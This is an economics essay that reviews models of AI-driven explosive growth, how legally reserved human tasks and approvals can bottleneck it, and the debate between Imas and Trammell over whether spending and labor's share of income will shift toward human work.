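Trammell's simplest model gives consumption and capital goods separate equations. Consumption in year t is

C(t) = u((1 − s) K(t), L),

where K is the stock of machines, L is human labor and s is the share of machine time that goes into building more machines. The function u describes how people value what machines and humans provide. The stock of machines changes by

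K(t + 1) − K(t) = s A K(t) − δ K(t),

where A is how many machines one machine could build in a year if it did nothing else, and δ is the fraction that wears out each year. Human labor appears only in the equation for consumption.

Suppose machines spend half their time building machines, so s is 0.5. If A is also 0.5 and 5% of machines wear out each year, every 100 machines build 25 new ones and lose 5. The stock grows 20% a year, which makes it about 1,470 times as large after 40 years. Machines spend the other half of their time producing what people consume, so that output grows by the same factor. If the number of musicians and the length of their concerts stay the same, the supply of live music doesn't grow, but the stock of machines still grows just as fast.

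But people may not feel 1,470 times better off. In Trammell's example, the value of consumption is 10(1 − e^(−M)) + (1 − e^(−L)), where M is the machine time devoted to consumption and L is the amount of live music. If M and L both start at 1, the total is 6.95. After M has risen 1,470-fold, it is 10.63, only 53% higher. Most of the shortfall arises because more machine-made goods add almost no further value, since even unlimited live music would add only another 0.37.

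In a review of the literature, Trammell and Korinek conclude that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth even without automated research, because machines could then replicate themselves. Automating research would speed up this change but might not be enough to cause it.

No supply chain works like this yet. In the interview with Patel, Trammell points out that people still add a lot of value earlier in the chain, even where a machine does the last step. Across the whole chain, capital receives only about half of the income from American computers and electronics.

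### One inspector for every machine

Now suppose the law requires a human to inspect each new machine. The economy starts with 100 machines, which can build 25 more a year, and its inspectors can pass exactly that many. A year later there are 120 machines, which could build 30 more, but the inspectors can still pass only 25. As the stock grows, more machines wear out each year. At 500 machines, the 25 new ones only replace the 25 that wear out, so the stock never exceeds five times its starting level.

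The inspectors might be one worker in ten thousand, so counting workers would put f close to zero, but the limit depends on how fast they work. In *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, AI can make people more productive at tasks that still need them. If it made the inspectors 2% faster every year, the stock of machines would eventually grow 2% a year too, still far below 20%.

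Trammell thinks people are unlikely to hold back capital in this way. Once machines can do everything human minds and bodies can, he expects capital to produce capital, unless buyers care strongly about having people involved even in the early stages of production. Hardly anyone cares who assembled the robot that assembled their car, so he is probably right about preferences. But his argument doesn't cover the law, which often requires a human decision before anyone can build or sell something.

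### Approvals that take time

A human approval can also hold up a project by taking time. Suppose a factory takes 100 weeks to design, review and build, and officials need five of those weeks for the review. If machines do the other 95 weeks of work m times as fast, the project takes 5 + 95/m weeks. Even if that work became instant, the review would still take five weeks, so the project could never go more than 20 times as fast. In computer science, Amdahl's law describes a similar limit on how much extra processors can speed up a program.

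The limit can change if the officials reorganize the review:

| How officials do the five weeks of review | Speed-up if other work is 10 times as fast | If 100 times as fast | If instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the other work | 6.9-fold | 16.8-fold | 20-fold |
| Alongside the other work | 10.5-fold | 20-fold | 20-fold |
| After the other work, split among five officials working at once | 9.5-fold | 51-fold | 100-fold |

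Reviewing the project alongside the other work helps only while that work still takes time. Splitting the review among more officials raises the limit itself, but some delays can't be split. If the law gives the public five weeks to comment, for example, hiring more officials won't shorten that period.

These limits apply to a single project. A country with enough officials can run a thousand projects at once, each with its own five-week review. It can also review a design once and let companies build many copies, as European regulators do when they approve a type of car. In the earlier example, inspecting one machine from each batch of ten would raise the limit from 500 machines to 5,000, and inspecting only the design would remove the limit.

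Projects can't run side by side when each one depends on the last. If engineers need the results from one generation of robots before they can design the next, and each generation needs a five-week review, ten generations take at least 50 weeks.

In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) describes a similar problem in fully automated research. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, make and test improvements, probably over several rounds. Better tools, such as an accurate simulator of the production line, would let them test more ideas at once. Trammell argues that if such tools improve too slowly, automated research might speed up growth without making it accelerate indefinitely. A simulator can't shorten a review period set by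 law, though regulators might agree to accept its results.

The length of a delay matters more than its share of today's schedule. Suppose the stock of machines can at most double between one approval and the next. With a five-week review, it could double about ten times a year, a thousandfold increase. With a two-year review it could grow at most 41% a year, and with a ten-year review only 7%. So whether a 20-fold limit on how much each project can speed up leaves room for explosive growth depends on how long the project takes now.

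### Where real reservations sit

Most tasks reserved by preference or status are at the end of the production chain. A Mass, a chess match and a bar band's set go straight to the people who want them, and factories don't need them to operate. Therapy and most jury trials are also near the end. A country could reserve all of this work for humans forever and still keep increasing its number of machines.

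The law reserves some tasks for people earlier in production. Local officials decide whether companies can build factories, power lines and data centers, and faster construction robots don't remove the need for their approval. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites reports that local opposition stopped at least 20 American data center projects in the first three months of 2026. Over three years, developers canceled projects worth $85 billion.

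Drug trials slow research partly because people have to approve them and partly because regulators want evidence from human patients, whom machines can't replace. If a trial has to show that a drug prevents heart attacks over five years, automating the regulator wouldn't remove the five-year wait unless the regulator accepted a prediction instead. Slow trials can lead to many deaths, but they don't slow the production of chips or robots.

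Safety approvals for AI models could have a larger effect on growth, because AI companies use their models to develop new ones. A law requiring human approval before a company used a new model in its own research would put a reserved task inside that process. If the law applied only to public release, the company could continue its research while it waited for approval, though it would earn less money to pay for that research.

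Some reservations affect several sectors. Theaters and chip factories both need a company officer to sign their leases. Pilots fly tourists as well as engineers on their way to repair machines. Judges sentence burglars and also hear lawsuits against new power stations. Authorship rules in mathematics apply to research, but they limit little because engineers can use a theorem no matter who gets credit for it.

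### Automated science without an explosion

Restrepo extends his growth model to include science. Output is now Z × F, where Z is the level of technology and F depends on the work that people and machines do in production. Technology grows at the rate

g_Z = G / Z^β,

where G is the amount of scientific work and β, which is greater than zero, measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Once machines can do all scientific work, G grows at the same rate as compute, g_Q. For technology to grow steadily, Z^β has to grow at that rate too, so β × g_Z = g_Q and technology grows at g_Q/β. The economy also has more compute for production, which adds another g_Q to the growth of output:

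g_Y = g_Q (1/β + 1).

If compute grows 20% a year and β is 2, technology grows 10% a year and output grows 30%. That would only just meet Erdil and Besiroglu's definition of explosive growth, and the rate stays at 30% instead of rising. It stays constant because Restrepo assumes that neither a richer economy nor better technology makes compute grow faster. He notes that an explosion would require "an exploding amount of compute".

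He also assumes that machines can eventually do all the work in both science and production. Keeping some of it human changes the long-run growth rates, assuming the number of people stays fixed and nothing else can make up for a shortage of bottleneck work:

| What stays human | Growth of technology | Growth of output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | 30% |
| Supplementary consumption work, such as a hotel pianist's | 10% | 30% |
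| A bottleneck task in research | 0% | 20% |
| A bottleneck task in production | 10% | 10% |

The last row assumes that better technology also makes the remaining human work more productive, which is doubtful for some services. It also assumes that compute keeps growing 20% a year while a human task holds back the rest of production. If the reserved task were a step in building chip factories, compute would grow more slowly. If compute grew 5% a year and machines did all the other work, output would grow only 7.5% a year.

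### Reserved tasks in models of takeoff

Takeoff models mostly leave out reserved tasks. The paper that introduces *GATE* says future versions may include regulations that restrict the automation of occupations such as lawyers and judges. The current version lets users tax hardware or cap the size of training runs, but it has no setting for tasks reserved by law.

A user of GATE could imitate reserved tasks by making the last 5% of tasks extremely hard to automate. But GATE has only one kind of output, which goes to either consumption or investment, so this would slow growth in the supply of data centers as well as concerts. If only consumption tasks stayed human, GATE would overstate the slowdown in investment and AI progress.

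If some research tasks stayed reserved for humans, GATE could instead predict automation too early. In GATE, spending on research buys better chips and software, and the model doesn't track which research tasks need a person. It also leaves out research outside AI, so reserving drug trials for humans would not change its results.

Davidson's 2023 takeoff model separates the production of goods and services from research on chips and software, which AI can automate at different times. His estimate of a roughly three-year takeoff depends mainly on better software and rapidly growing investment in chips, so reserving the work of priests and musicians for humans would barely affect it. But reserving some research tasks could lengthen the last part of the transition considerably, because that is when Davidson expects AI to do most of the research.

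Davidson has since worked with three economists on a set of slides titled *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2025). The slides open with a quotation that makes a bold case for ignoring reserved consumption tasks: regulation could easily slow the use of AI in medicine and law, but automating AI research would be "enough to kick off intense feedback loops", and automated engineers would then solve whatever problems still prevented full automation. That may be true of technical problems, but automated engineers couldn't remove a legal requirement for a human judge.

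The resulting paper, *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), supports much of this argument. In one simulation, machines do all software research but only 5% of the work in other sectors, and growth still becomes infinite within six years. Real growth can't become infinite, but the result shows how little an economy-wide f may reveal about growth. Priests, therapists and musicians could all keep their jobs in this simulation without changing the result.

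Reserving part of software research for humans would change the simulation's result, because the simulation assumes that machines do all of that research. Davidson and colleagues also find that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough, but a permanently reserved research task would eventually stop that advance. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) notes that Jones and Tonetti's model has hard-to-automate tasks in both the production of goods and the search for ideas, which is partly why they are more pessimistic about growth.

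### Human tasks inside AI research

In the simplest feedback loop in AI research, better algorithms produce more capable AI, which helps find still better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues show that because consumption plays no part in this loop, progress in algorithms could accelerate while the wider economy does not. The acceleration sustains itself only if a 1% improvement in algorithms raises the pace of further improvement by more than 1%.

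Reserved consumption tasks can affect this loop only indirectly. A hospital that has to keep its human nurses may spend less on AI, which would leave AI companies with less revenue to buy chips and data. Reserved research tasks affect the loop directly. If a person had to approve every experiment, a more capable model would help less, because it couldn't speed up the approvals.

Cunningham and colleagues think the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself. They calculated in September 2026 that this would require each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of benchmark results, to make AI research about 15% more productive. Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold productivity gain from AI, which is probably too high, but even that would imply a gain of only 9% per point since early 2025. The gain per point seems to be rising, however, so Cunningham and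 colleagues don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, applies the ceiling formula to AI research. If L people work on it and f is the share of research tasks that machines can't do, the total research effort can't exceed

L × (1/f)^(1/(1 − σ)).

The model assumes that the number of researchers and chips stays fixed. For progress to keep accelerating, the ceiling on research and the efficiency of AI must both more than double each time cumulative research effort doubles. The efficiency gains let the same chips do enough research to approach the ceiling. Tadepalli estimates that the ceiling rises about 11-fold with each doubling, while efficiency rises 2.1-fold, which is barely enough. Both conditions hold in 49% of the simulations, which allow for uncertainty in the data.

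In this model, f keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, so the ceiling keeps rising. A law that permanently reserved 5% of research tasks for humans would stop the ceiling from rising. With Tadepalli's σ of 0.61, research could still reach about 2,200 times what the people could do without machines. Progress might accelerate enormously before it slowed as ideas became harder to find. But if the reserved tasks were approvals that nothing else could replace, σ would be close to zero and the limit would be only 20 times what the people could do without machines.

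Tadepalli's method wouldn't detect such a law. It uses the length of the tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person, to estimate how quickly f shrinks. A ten-minute safety approval would look like one of the easiest tasks to automate, even if the law never allowed a machine to do it.

Reserved tasks in chip production would affect AI research more slowly. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) points out that some feedback loops take months while others, such as designing a successor to today's most advanced chipmaking machines, take decades. A slow permit for a chip factory wouldn't stop researchers from improving software on the chips they already have. But the shortest loops improve only a small part of what makes AI better, and their gains would probably run out quickly if nothing else changed. If software research on existing chips also ran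 out of gains, further progress would depend on new chips, and the slow permit could then delay it.

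## Will spending shift toward human work?

Reserving concerts, sermons and funerals for people needn't slow the production of machines, but it could change who earns the income. Once machines make most things cheaply, people may spend most of their money on the few things that stay scarce. Imas expects spending to move toward human work as people get richer, but Trammell thinks labor's share of income will probably fall toward zero in the long run. However, Trammell also came up with the simplest example of how labor's share could rise to nearly 100%.

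### How the labor share could rise

In his Forethought essay, Trammell starts with the case against his own conclusion. He uses the same formula for the value of consumption as in the earlier example of machines that build machines:

u = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L)),

where K is now the amount of machine-made goods and L is the amount of human services. However much people consume, machine-made goods can add at most 10 to the total and human services at most 1. Nobody in this example needs human services to live well.

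In a competitive market, prices are proportional to what one more unit adds to u. That is 10e^(−K) for machine-made goods and e^(−L) for human services. Suppose L stays at 1, because there are only so many people, while K grows:

| Machine-made goods (K) | Price of one, if a unit of human service costs 1 | Total spending on machine-made goods | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 9% |
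| 5 | 0.18 | 0.92 | 52% |
| 10 | 0.0012 | 0.012 | 99% |

At first, most spending goes to machine-made goods, but then their price falls faster than their quantity rises, as with 7Up in Trammell's soda market. When K doubles from 5 to 10, the price of each machine-made good falls by a factor of almost 150, and nearly all income goes to the people who provide human services. If each doubling cut the price by less than half, labor's share of income would fall instead.

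Human services can account for the 99% while providing only a small part of people's satisfaction. If they all vanished when K is 10, u would fall only from 10.63 to 10. Prices reflect what one more unit is worth, which is why diamonds cost more than water even though people could easily live without diamonds.

Under the same formula, human services are also a luxury. Suppose K is 5 for the average person. At the resulting prices, someone with less than 38% of the average budget buys only machine-made goods. Someone with the average budget spends 52% of it on human services, and someone with an enormous budget spends about 83%. So the labor share could also rise because everyone gets richer, and Imas relies mainly on this second mechanism.

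### What richer people buy

Imas argues that AI will make ordinary goods cheaper and leave people with more money to spend. He expects them to spend much of it on things they want more as their incomes rise, and he expects many of these to involve other people, as education, care and dining out do. If this work is not automated, the Baumol effect will raise its share of spending further.

His main evidence is a historical study, *Structural Change with Long-run Income and Price Effects* (Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri, 2020), which separates the effects of rising incomes and changing prices on how employment moved between agriculture, manufacturing and services in 39 countries after the Second World War. Imas writes that income accounts for over 75% of the change, while the figure in the 2020 version of the paper is over 73%. The 73% figure comes from the shift between manufacturing and services,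 where prices alone explained 27% of the movement that the model predicted. Between agriculture and manufacturing, prices explained only 2%.

Data on American households show the same pattern. When a typical family's total spending rises by 10%, its spending on services rises by about 12%, on manufactured goods by 8% and on agricultural goods by 4%. But estimates of how much of the shift in spending comes from income and how much from prices depend on the method. Comin and colleagues acknowledge that an earlier study of the United States by Timo Boppart found that the two mattered about equally.

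A bigger problem for Imas's argument is that these three sectors don't separate human work from machine work. Services include online banking and video streaming as well as nursing. As countries got richer, they employed more service workers partly because machines couldn't do the work. The study is therefore good evidence that richer people want different things, but it does little to show that they want a human to provide them.

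*The Race Between Preferences and Technology* (Hubmer, 2023) combines data on what American households buy with data on how much labor goes into each product. It finds that richer households spend a larger share of their money on labor-intensive goods and services. Imas adds that in 2022 the top fifth of households by income spent about 4.3 times as much as the bottom fifth overall, and that the ratio was much larger for in-person dining, entertainment and education. He also notes that billionaires buy handmade clothes and hand-prepared food. But these spending patterns don't show whether rich households prefer human work or buy it for lack of a good substitute. A family might have hired a tutor because she was human, or because no software taught as well.

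Imas thinks this demand will last because people want some things, such as Armani suits, partly because others want them and can't have them. He expects spending on exclusive things to keep rising with income because the desire to have more than one's neighbors, unlike the appetite for food, has no limit. His evidence that human work suits this desire especially well comes from his auctions of art prints, in which exclusivity added more value when a human had made the work.

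He also argues that factories replaced so many craftsmen because most families in the industrial era had little money, and a machine-made shirt met the basic need at a tiny fraction of the old price. Once such goods cost almost nothing, he says, people can afford to care again about who made them.

### New things to buy

Trammell's main reply is that people will have new things to buy. He imagines economists in Mongolia in the year 1000 applying his formula to horses, cheese, yurts and songs. They might have predicted that people would get better at producing the first three and then tire of them, until singers earned nearly all the income. After a thousand years of growth, singers still earn almost none of it, because people invented things like cars and smartphones, which no number of horses could replace.

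The original Coca-Cola has similarly lost ground, falling from over 50% of American soda sales in 1940 to under 20% today. This happened even though the company can limit the supply of Coke to the most profitable amount, which puts it in a stronger position than workers who compete with one another. Besides making more 7Up, its rivals developed new drinks that enough customers liked better.

To include inventions, Trammell changes the first part of his formula to N(1 − e^(−K/N)). N is the most that machine-made goods can add to people's well-being, and new products raise it. Suppose N and K both start at 10 and L stays at 1, which gives a labor share of 9%. If K then grows tenfold, to 100, the labor share depends on N:

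| N when K reaches 100 | Labor share |
|---|---|
| 10 (no useful new products) | 99% |
| 30 | 9% |
| 100 | 1% |

In this example, when machine-made goods become ten times as plentiful, the labor share rises if new products raise N less than about threefold and falls if they raise it more. For the next tenfold increase in K, N would have to rise about sixfold to keep the labor share at 9%, so inventors would have to raise N by a larger factor each time to stop the share from rising.

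Nobody has measured N, but Hubmer's results provide some indirect evidence. He found that economic growth raised the American labor share because people shifted their spending toward labor-intensive goods as they got richer, while cheaper equipment lowered it by replacing workers. These effects roughly canceled out until about 1980, and then the labor share fell. In his 2018 draft, Hubmer attributes the change to equipment prices, which began to fall faster in the early 1980s.

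Trammell thinks this reflects new products and new uses for machines, though he notes that Hubmer doesn't present it that way. Hubmer also estimates that the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is above 1, whereas most studies put it below 1. His estimate covers the whole supply chain of each product, so it doesn't measure quite the same thing as studies of single firms or industries.

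Trammell also doubts that the spending of today's rich can tell us much about the future. In a comment on Imas's essay, he argued that the budget of someone in medieval England with 40 times the average income would be a poor guide to how an American with $40,000 spends money today. The rich have spent more than the poor on human performers since the Dark Ages, and the world has become hundreds of times richer, yet performers still receive almost none of total spending. But the habits of today's rich are somewhat more informative than Trammell allows, because some billionaires still buy from a weaver when they could buy factory-made clothes, a choice medieval lords didn't have.

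Performers are also only a small part of Imas's relational sector. The share of spending that goes to teaching and nursing may well have risen over the centuries, but that supports his argument only if people would still want humans to do this work once machines could.

People bought cars and smartphones with money they could have spent on singers, but workers designed and built those products, so labor's share of total income stayed near 60%. If machines design and build the next inventions, the money people spend on those inventions will go to the machines' owners.

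Imas conceded in an interview with Patel that the labor share would go to zero if the variety of machine-made goods grew fast enough and the variety of human services did not. But he thinks many human services haven't been invented yet, and notes that six in ten of today's jobs didn't exist in 1940. Trammell concedes that even a quintillion-dollar effort might not produce entertainment that people prefer to Lionel Messi or Magnus Carlsen.

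Recent computing prices show that demand from new uses can grow faster than supply, at least for a while. Patel pointed out that an H100, an Nvidia chip used for AI, cost more to rent in 2026 than it had three years earlier, although the world had far more computing power and better chips. As AI models improved, the same chip could do more valuable work.

### Time and other scarce things

Human services also take time to enjoy. Most people would turn down a free ride on a slow, bumpy horse if they could take a car, and Trammell thinks they may come to see many human services in the same way. He illustrates this with another formula:

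u = (1 − L) × N(1 − e^(−K)) + L,

where L is now the fraction of people's time that they spend on human services, and N is the quality of the machine-made alternative. When machine-made goods are plentiful, all of a person's time is worth 1 if she spends it on human services and N if she spends it on machine-made ones. If N is 0.8, she spends all her time on human services. If N rises to 1.2, she spends none, even if they are free.

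The all-or-nothing result comes from assuming that people enjoy the hundredth concert of the year as much as the first. People who like variety would go to fewer concerts rather than none. But the basic argument still holds because everyone's time is limited, and Imas accepts that this matters. The argument also applies to some objects, because a handmade chair takes up room that a more comfortable one could fill.

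Things other than human work will also be scarce. Trammell's examples include minerals, natural beaches, historical artifacts and cleared flight paths for private jets. Someone who wants what others can't have could buy a beach instead of a chef's time. Imas agrees that land, energy and computing power may absorb a lot of income. He claims only that human work can remain a substantial part of the economy alongside them.

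Other goods keep their value because people use them to compete. Suppose two rival armies have 100 drones each. Ten more would give one side a 10% lead. If both armies had 200, ten more would give a lead of only 5%, so each drone would be worth about half as much. With twice as many drones at half the price, total spending on them would stay the same. This spending would keep the labor share from reaching 100% but wouldn't push it to zero. If victory went to whichever side had slightly more drones, an extra drone could keep its value, and military spending could take a growing share of income. AI lawyers, cybersecurity and marketing could lead to similar contests.

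Some people may also never tire of what machines can provide. They might want to live longer or to pay for research into new products. Trammell also gives the example of a utilitarian philanthropist who uses machines to create happy artificial minds. She would value the billionth mind as much as the first, so she would always have a use for more machines.

### Status through wealth

Imas expects the rich to compete by buying exclusive human work. Trammell replies that they can also compete by owning more than their rivals. People often accept lower returns to own a sports team, a newspaper or a famous hotel, and he thinks Elon Musk bought Twitter partly for similar reasons. In the purest case, the rich compete only to rank higher on a list of fortunes. Patel noted that Mark Zuckerberg may hire martial arts instructors, but he keeps most of his wealth in Meta stock.

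Over time, people who prefer to reinvest would own more of the economy. Suppose two people start with equal fortunes. One reinvests almost everything, and her fortune grows 10% a year. The other spends heavily on human services such as live music, and his grows 5%. After 50 years she has about ten times as much as he does. Even if his tastes never change, they have much less effect on what the economy produces.

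Imas points out that rich industrialists eventually spent their fortunes, often on libraries. Accumulating money was part of how they won other people's admiration, and it ended when they died. Trammell and Patel reply that heirs and foundations broke up those fortunes, and that longer lives or better-designed trusts might prevent such breakups in future. A few fortunes that stayed intact and grew faster than everything else would be enough to change the overall pattern of spending.

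Imas also argues that if people tire of machine-made goods, investing will pay less and the rich will consume more. This could happen even if the number of machines grows fast. If an investor's one robot builds 99 more in a year but the price of robots falls by 99%, her 100 robots are worth only as much as the first one was. The lower price won't discourage her from accumulating robots, though, if she wants them for their own sake.

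### A smaller share or none?

Trammell is mainly interested in where the labor share ends up, and Imas in which sectors people spend money on and work in as AI makes other goods cheap. Imas claims that labor will remain a substantial part of the economy, not that the labor share will rise or even stay where it is. A fall from 60% to 25% would be compatible with his view, but a fall to 1% would not.

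Albrecht (2026) makes a similar distinction in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, a reply to an essay by Trammell and Patel. He argues that the labor share can reach zero only if machines become perfect substitutes for people in everything, or if capital keeps growing forever relative to labor. The second case requires investment to stay profitable no matter how much capital exists.

Albrecht thinks rapid progress might prevent this. Suppose savers want a return of 4% a year. A machine that earns 20% of its price each year and loses 10% of its value leaves them 10%, so they keep investing. If better machines make it lose 18%, they get only 2% and stop adding machines. Labor might then keep 30% or 40% of income. But he assumes that a dollar of savings always buys the same amount of capital. If machines lose value because better ones are cheaper, each dollar buys more machine work every year,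 and the supply of that work can keep growing even if investment doesn't.

Restrepo concludes that labor's share of income falls to zero, because the cost of replacing workers with compute limits their wages while output keeps growing. By the estimates he cites, a human brain performs the equivalent of 10^15 to 10^18 operations a second, all of today's computers together can perform about 10^21, and computers could eventually reach 10^54. Eight billion brains would supply less than a trillionth of a trillionth of that total. Even if making up for the missing human touch took a billion times as much computing as a brain performs, labor's share would still be below a trillionth.

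That limit is very distant, because by the same estimates all human brains together still far outperform all computers. It also may not apply if some buyers would refuse a machine however cheap it was.

Society could also keep labor scarce by reserving tasks for humans. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* simulates a government that slows automation to raise wages. The government lets machines take over tasks until about year 14, then slows automation to a steady pace, so the human share of tasks keeps shrinking but never reaches zero. Without this policy, machines in the simulation would do every task within 20 years and wages would collapse.

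This supports Imas less than it may seem to. In the model, every task contributes to a single kind of output, so reserving tasks raises wages partly by holding back production of everything else. Nobody in the model pays extra for human work or buys more of it as they get richer. The simulation therefore describes a law against automation better than it describes a growing taste for human work.

### What happens to wages

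Total wages can rise even as labor's share of income falls, but most workers may still be worse off. Suppose 100 workers earn $60,000 each, or $6 million in total, and total wages later rise to $9 million. If one famous singer earns $5 million of that, the other 99 workers average about $40,000, a third less than before.

Total wages rise in Restrepo's model. He argues that workers could always set up a zone without AGI and produce what they produced before, so competitive wages for workers as a group can't fall below the old level. He assumes that labor and compute are the only scarce resources. If the workers in the zone also needed land or energy, they would have to outbid the owners of machines for it.

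Thompson and colleagues are less confident that workers would gain. They point out that Restrepo compares the AGI economy with one that has no automation, whereas today's economy is already partly automated. They add that wages have tended to fall when machines took over the most expert parts of a job, and that the owners of AI might gain enough political power to pay workers less than their work is worth.

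In another version of Korinek and Suh's model, workers differ in how complex a task they can do, and some become superstars like the singer. As machines advance, a shrinking group at the top earns more and more, while everyone else's pay falls to what a machine would earn. Trammell thinks the labor share could stay high in the same way, with a few top entertainers earning most of the wages. Income would then be about as concentrated as if the labor share had collapsed.

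Human services could spread the money more widely if they employed many nurses and waiters, and there is some precedent for this. *The Income Channel to Labor-Market Polarization* finds that the things people buy more of as they get richer rely heavily on both high-skill and low-skill workers. This shift in spending explains 42% of the rise in high-skill workers' relative wages in the United States between 1980 and 2016. For low-skill workers the figure is 210%, which means the shift alone would have raised their relative wages about twice as much as they actually rose.

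But broad demand for human services needs many customers with money. If a few thousand people owned all the machines, they could hire large staffs, but they couldn't attend millions of concerts or therapy sessions. Imas says his argument works best for rich countries, where people can pay for the change out of rising incomes. He is more worried about poorer countries whose workers make ordinary goods for export.

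In Trammell's first example, the pay for one unit of human service buys a tenth of a machine-made good when K is 1 and about 810 when K is 10, but in both cases it buys only one unit of someone else's service. A nurse could therefore own far more than she does today without being better able to afford a nurse's care.

### Growth that GDP can hide

If spending does shift toward human work, economic statistics may say little about what machines can do. Statisticians calculate the growth of real GDP, which removes the effect of inflation, roughly by weighting the growth of each category by its share of spending. Suppose people spend 90% of their money on human services, whose quantity doesn't grow, and 10% on machine-made goods, whose quantity grows 50% a year. Measured growth is then about

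0.9 × 0% + 0.1 × 50% = 5%.

If these shares stay the same for ten years, GDP rises by 63%, while the output of machine-made goods rises about 58-fold. The shares stay the same only if machine-made goods get a third cheaper every year relative to human services. If their price falls faster, machines' share of spending shrinks and measured growth slows, even though machine output is still growing at the same rate.

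In Trammell's first example, this happens within six years, as K grows 50% a year from 1 to 10. Measured consumption growth starts at about 45% a year, falls to 24% when K is 5, and is 0.6% when K reaches 10. Computing has already seen a milder version of this. In the interview with Patel, Trammell gave a pessimistic version of Moore's law, the long-running trend of chips becoming cheaper and more powerful, in which "every 18 months, the value of computation halves."

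The low figure is the right one for measuring how much better off consumers are. By the time K reaches 10, they have almost everything they want from machines, and another doubling of K does little for them. But it would be a poor guide to a country's military strength or research capacity, both of which may depend on the number of machines.

Heavy investment would make a takeoff easier to see in GDP, because new robots and data centers count toward GDP even if consumers never use them. If they made up 30% of spending and their quantity grew 50% a year, they alone would add 15 percentage points to growth. A takeoff could therefore stay hidden only if machines accounted for a small share of both consumption and investment spending. Economists would then have to detect it by counting robots and chips and measuring energy use directly.
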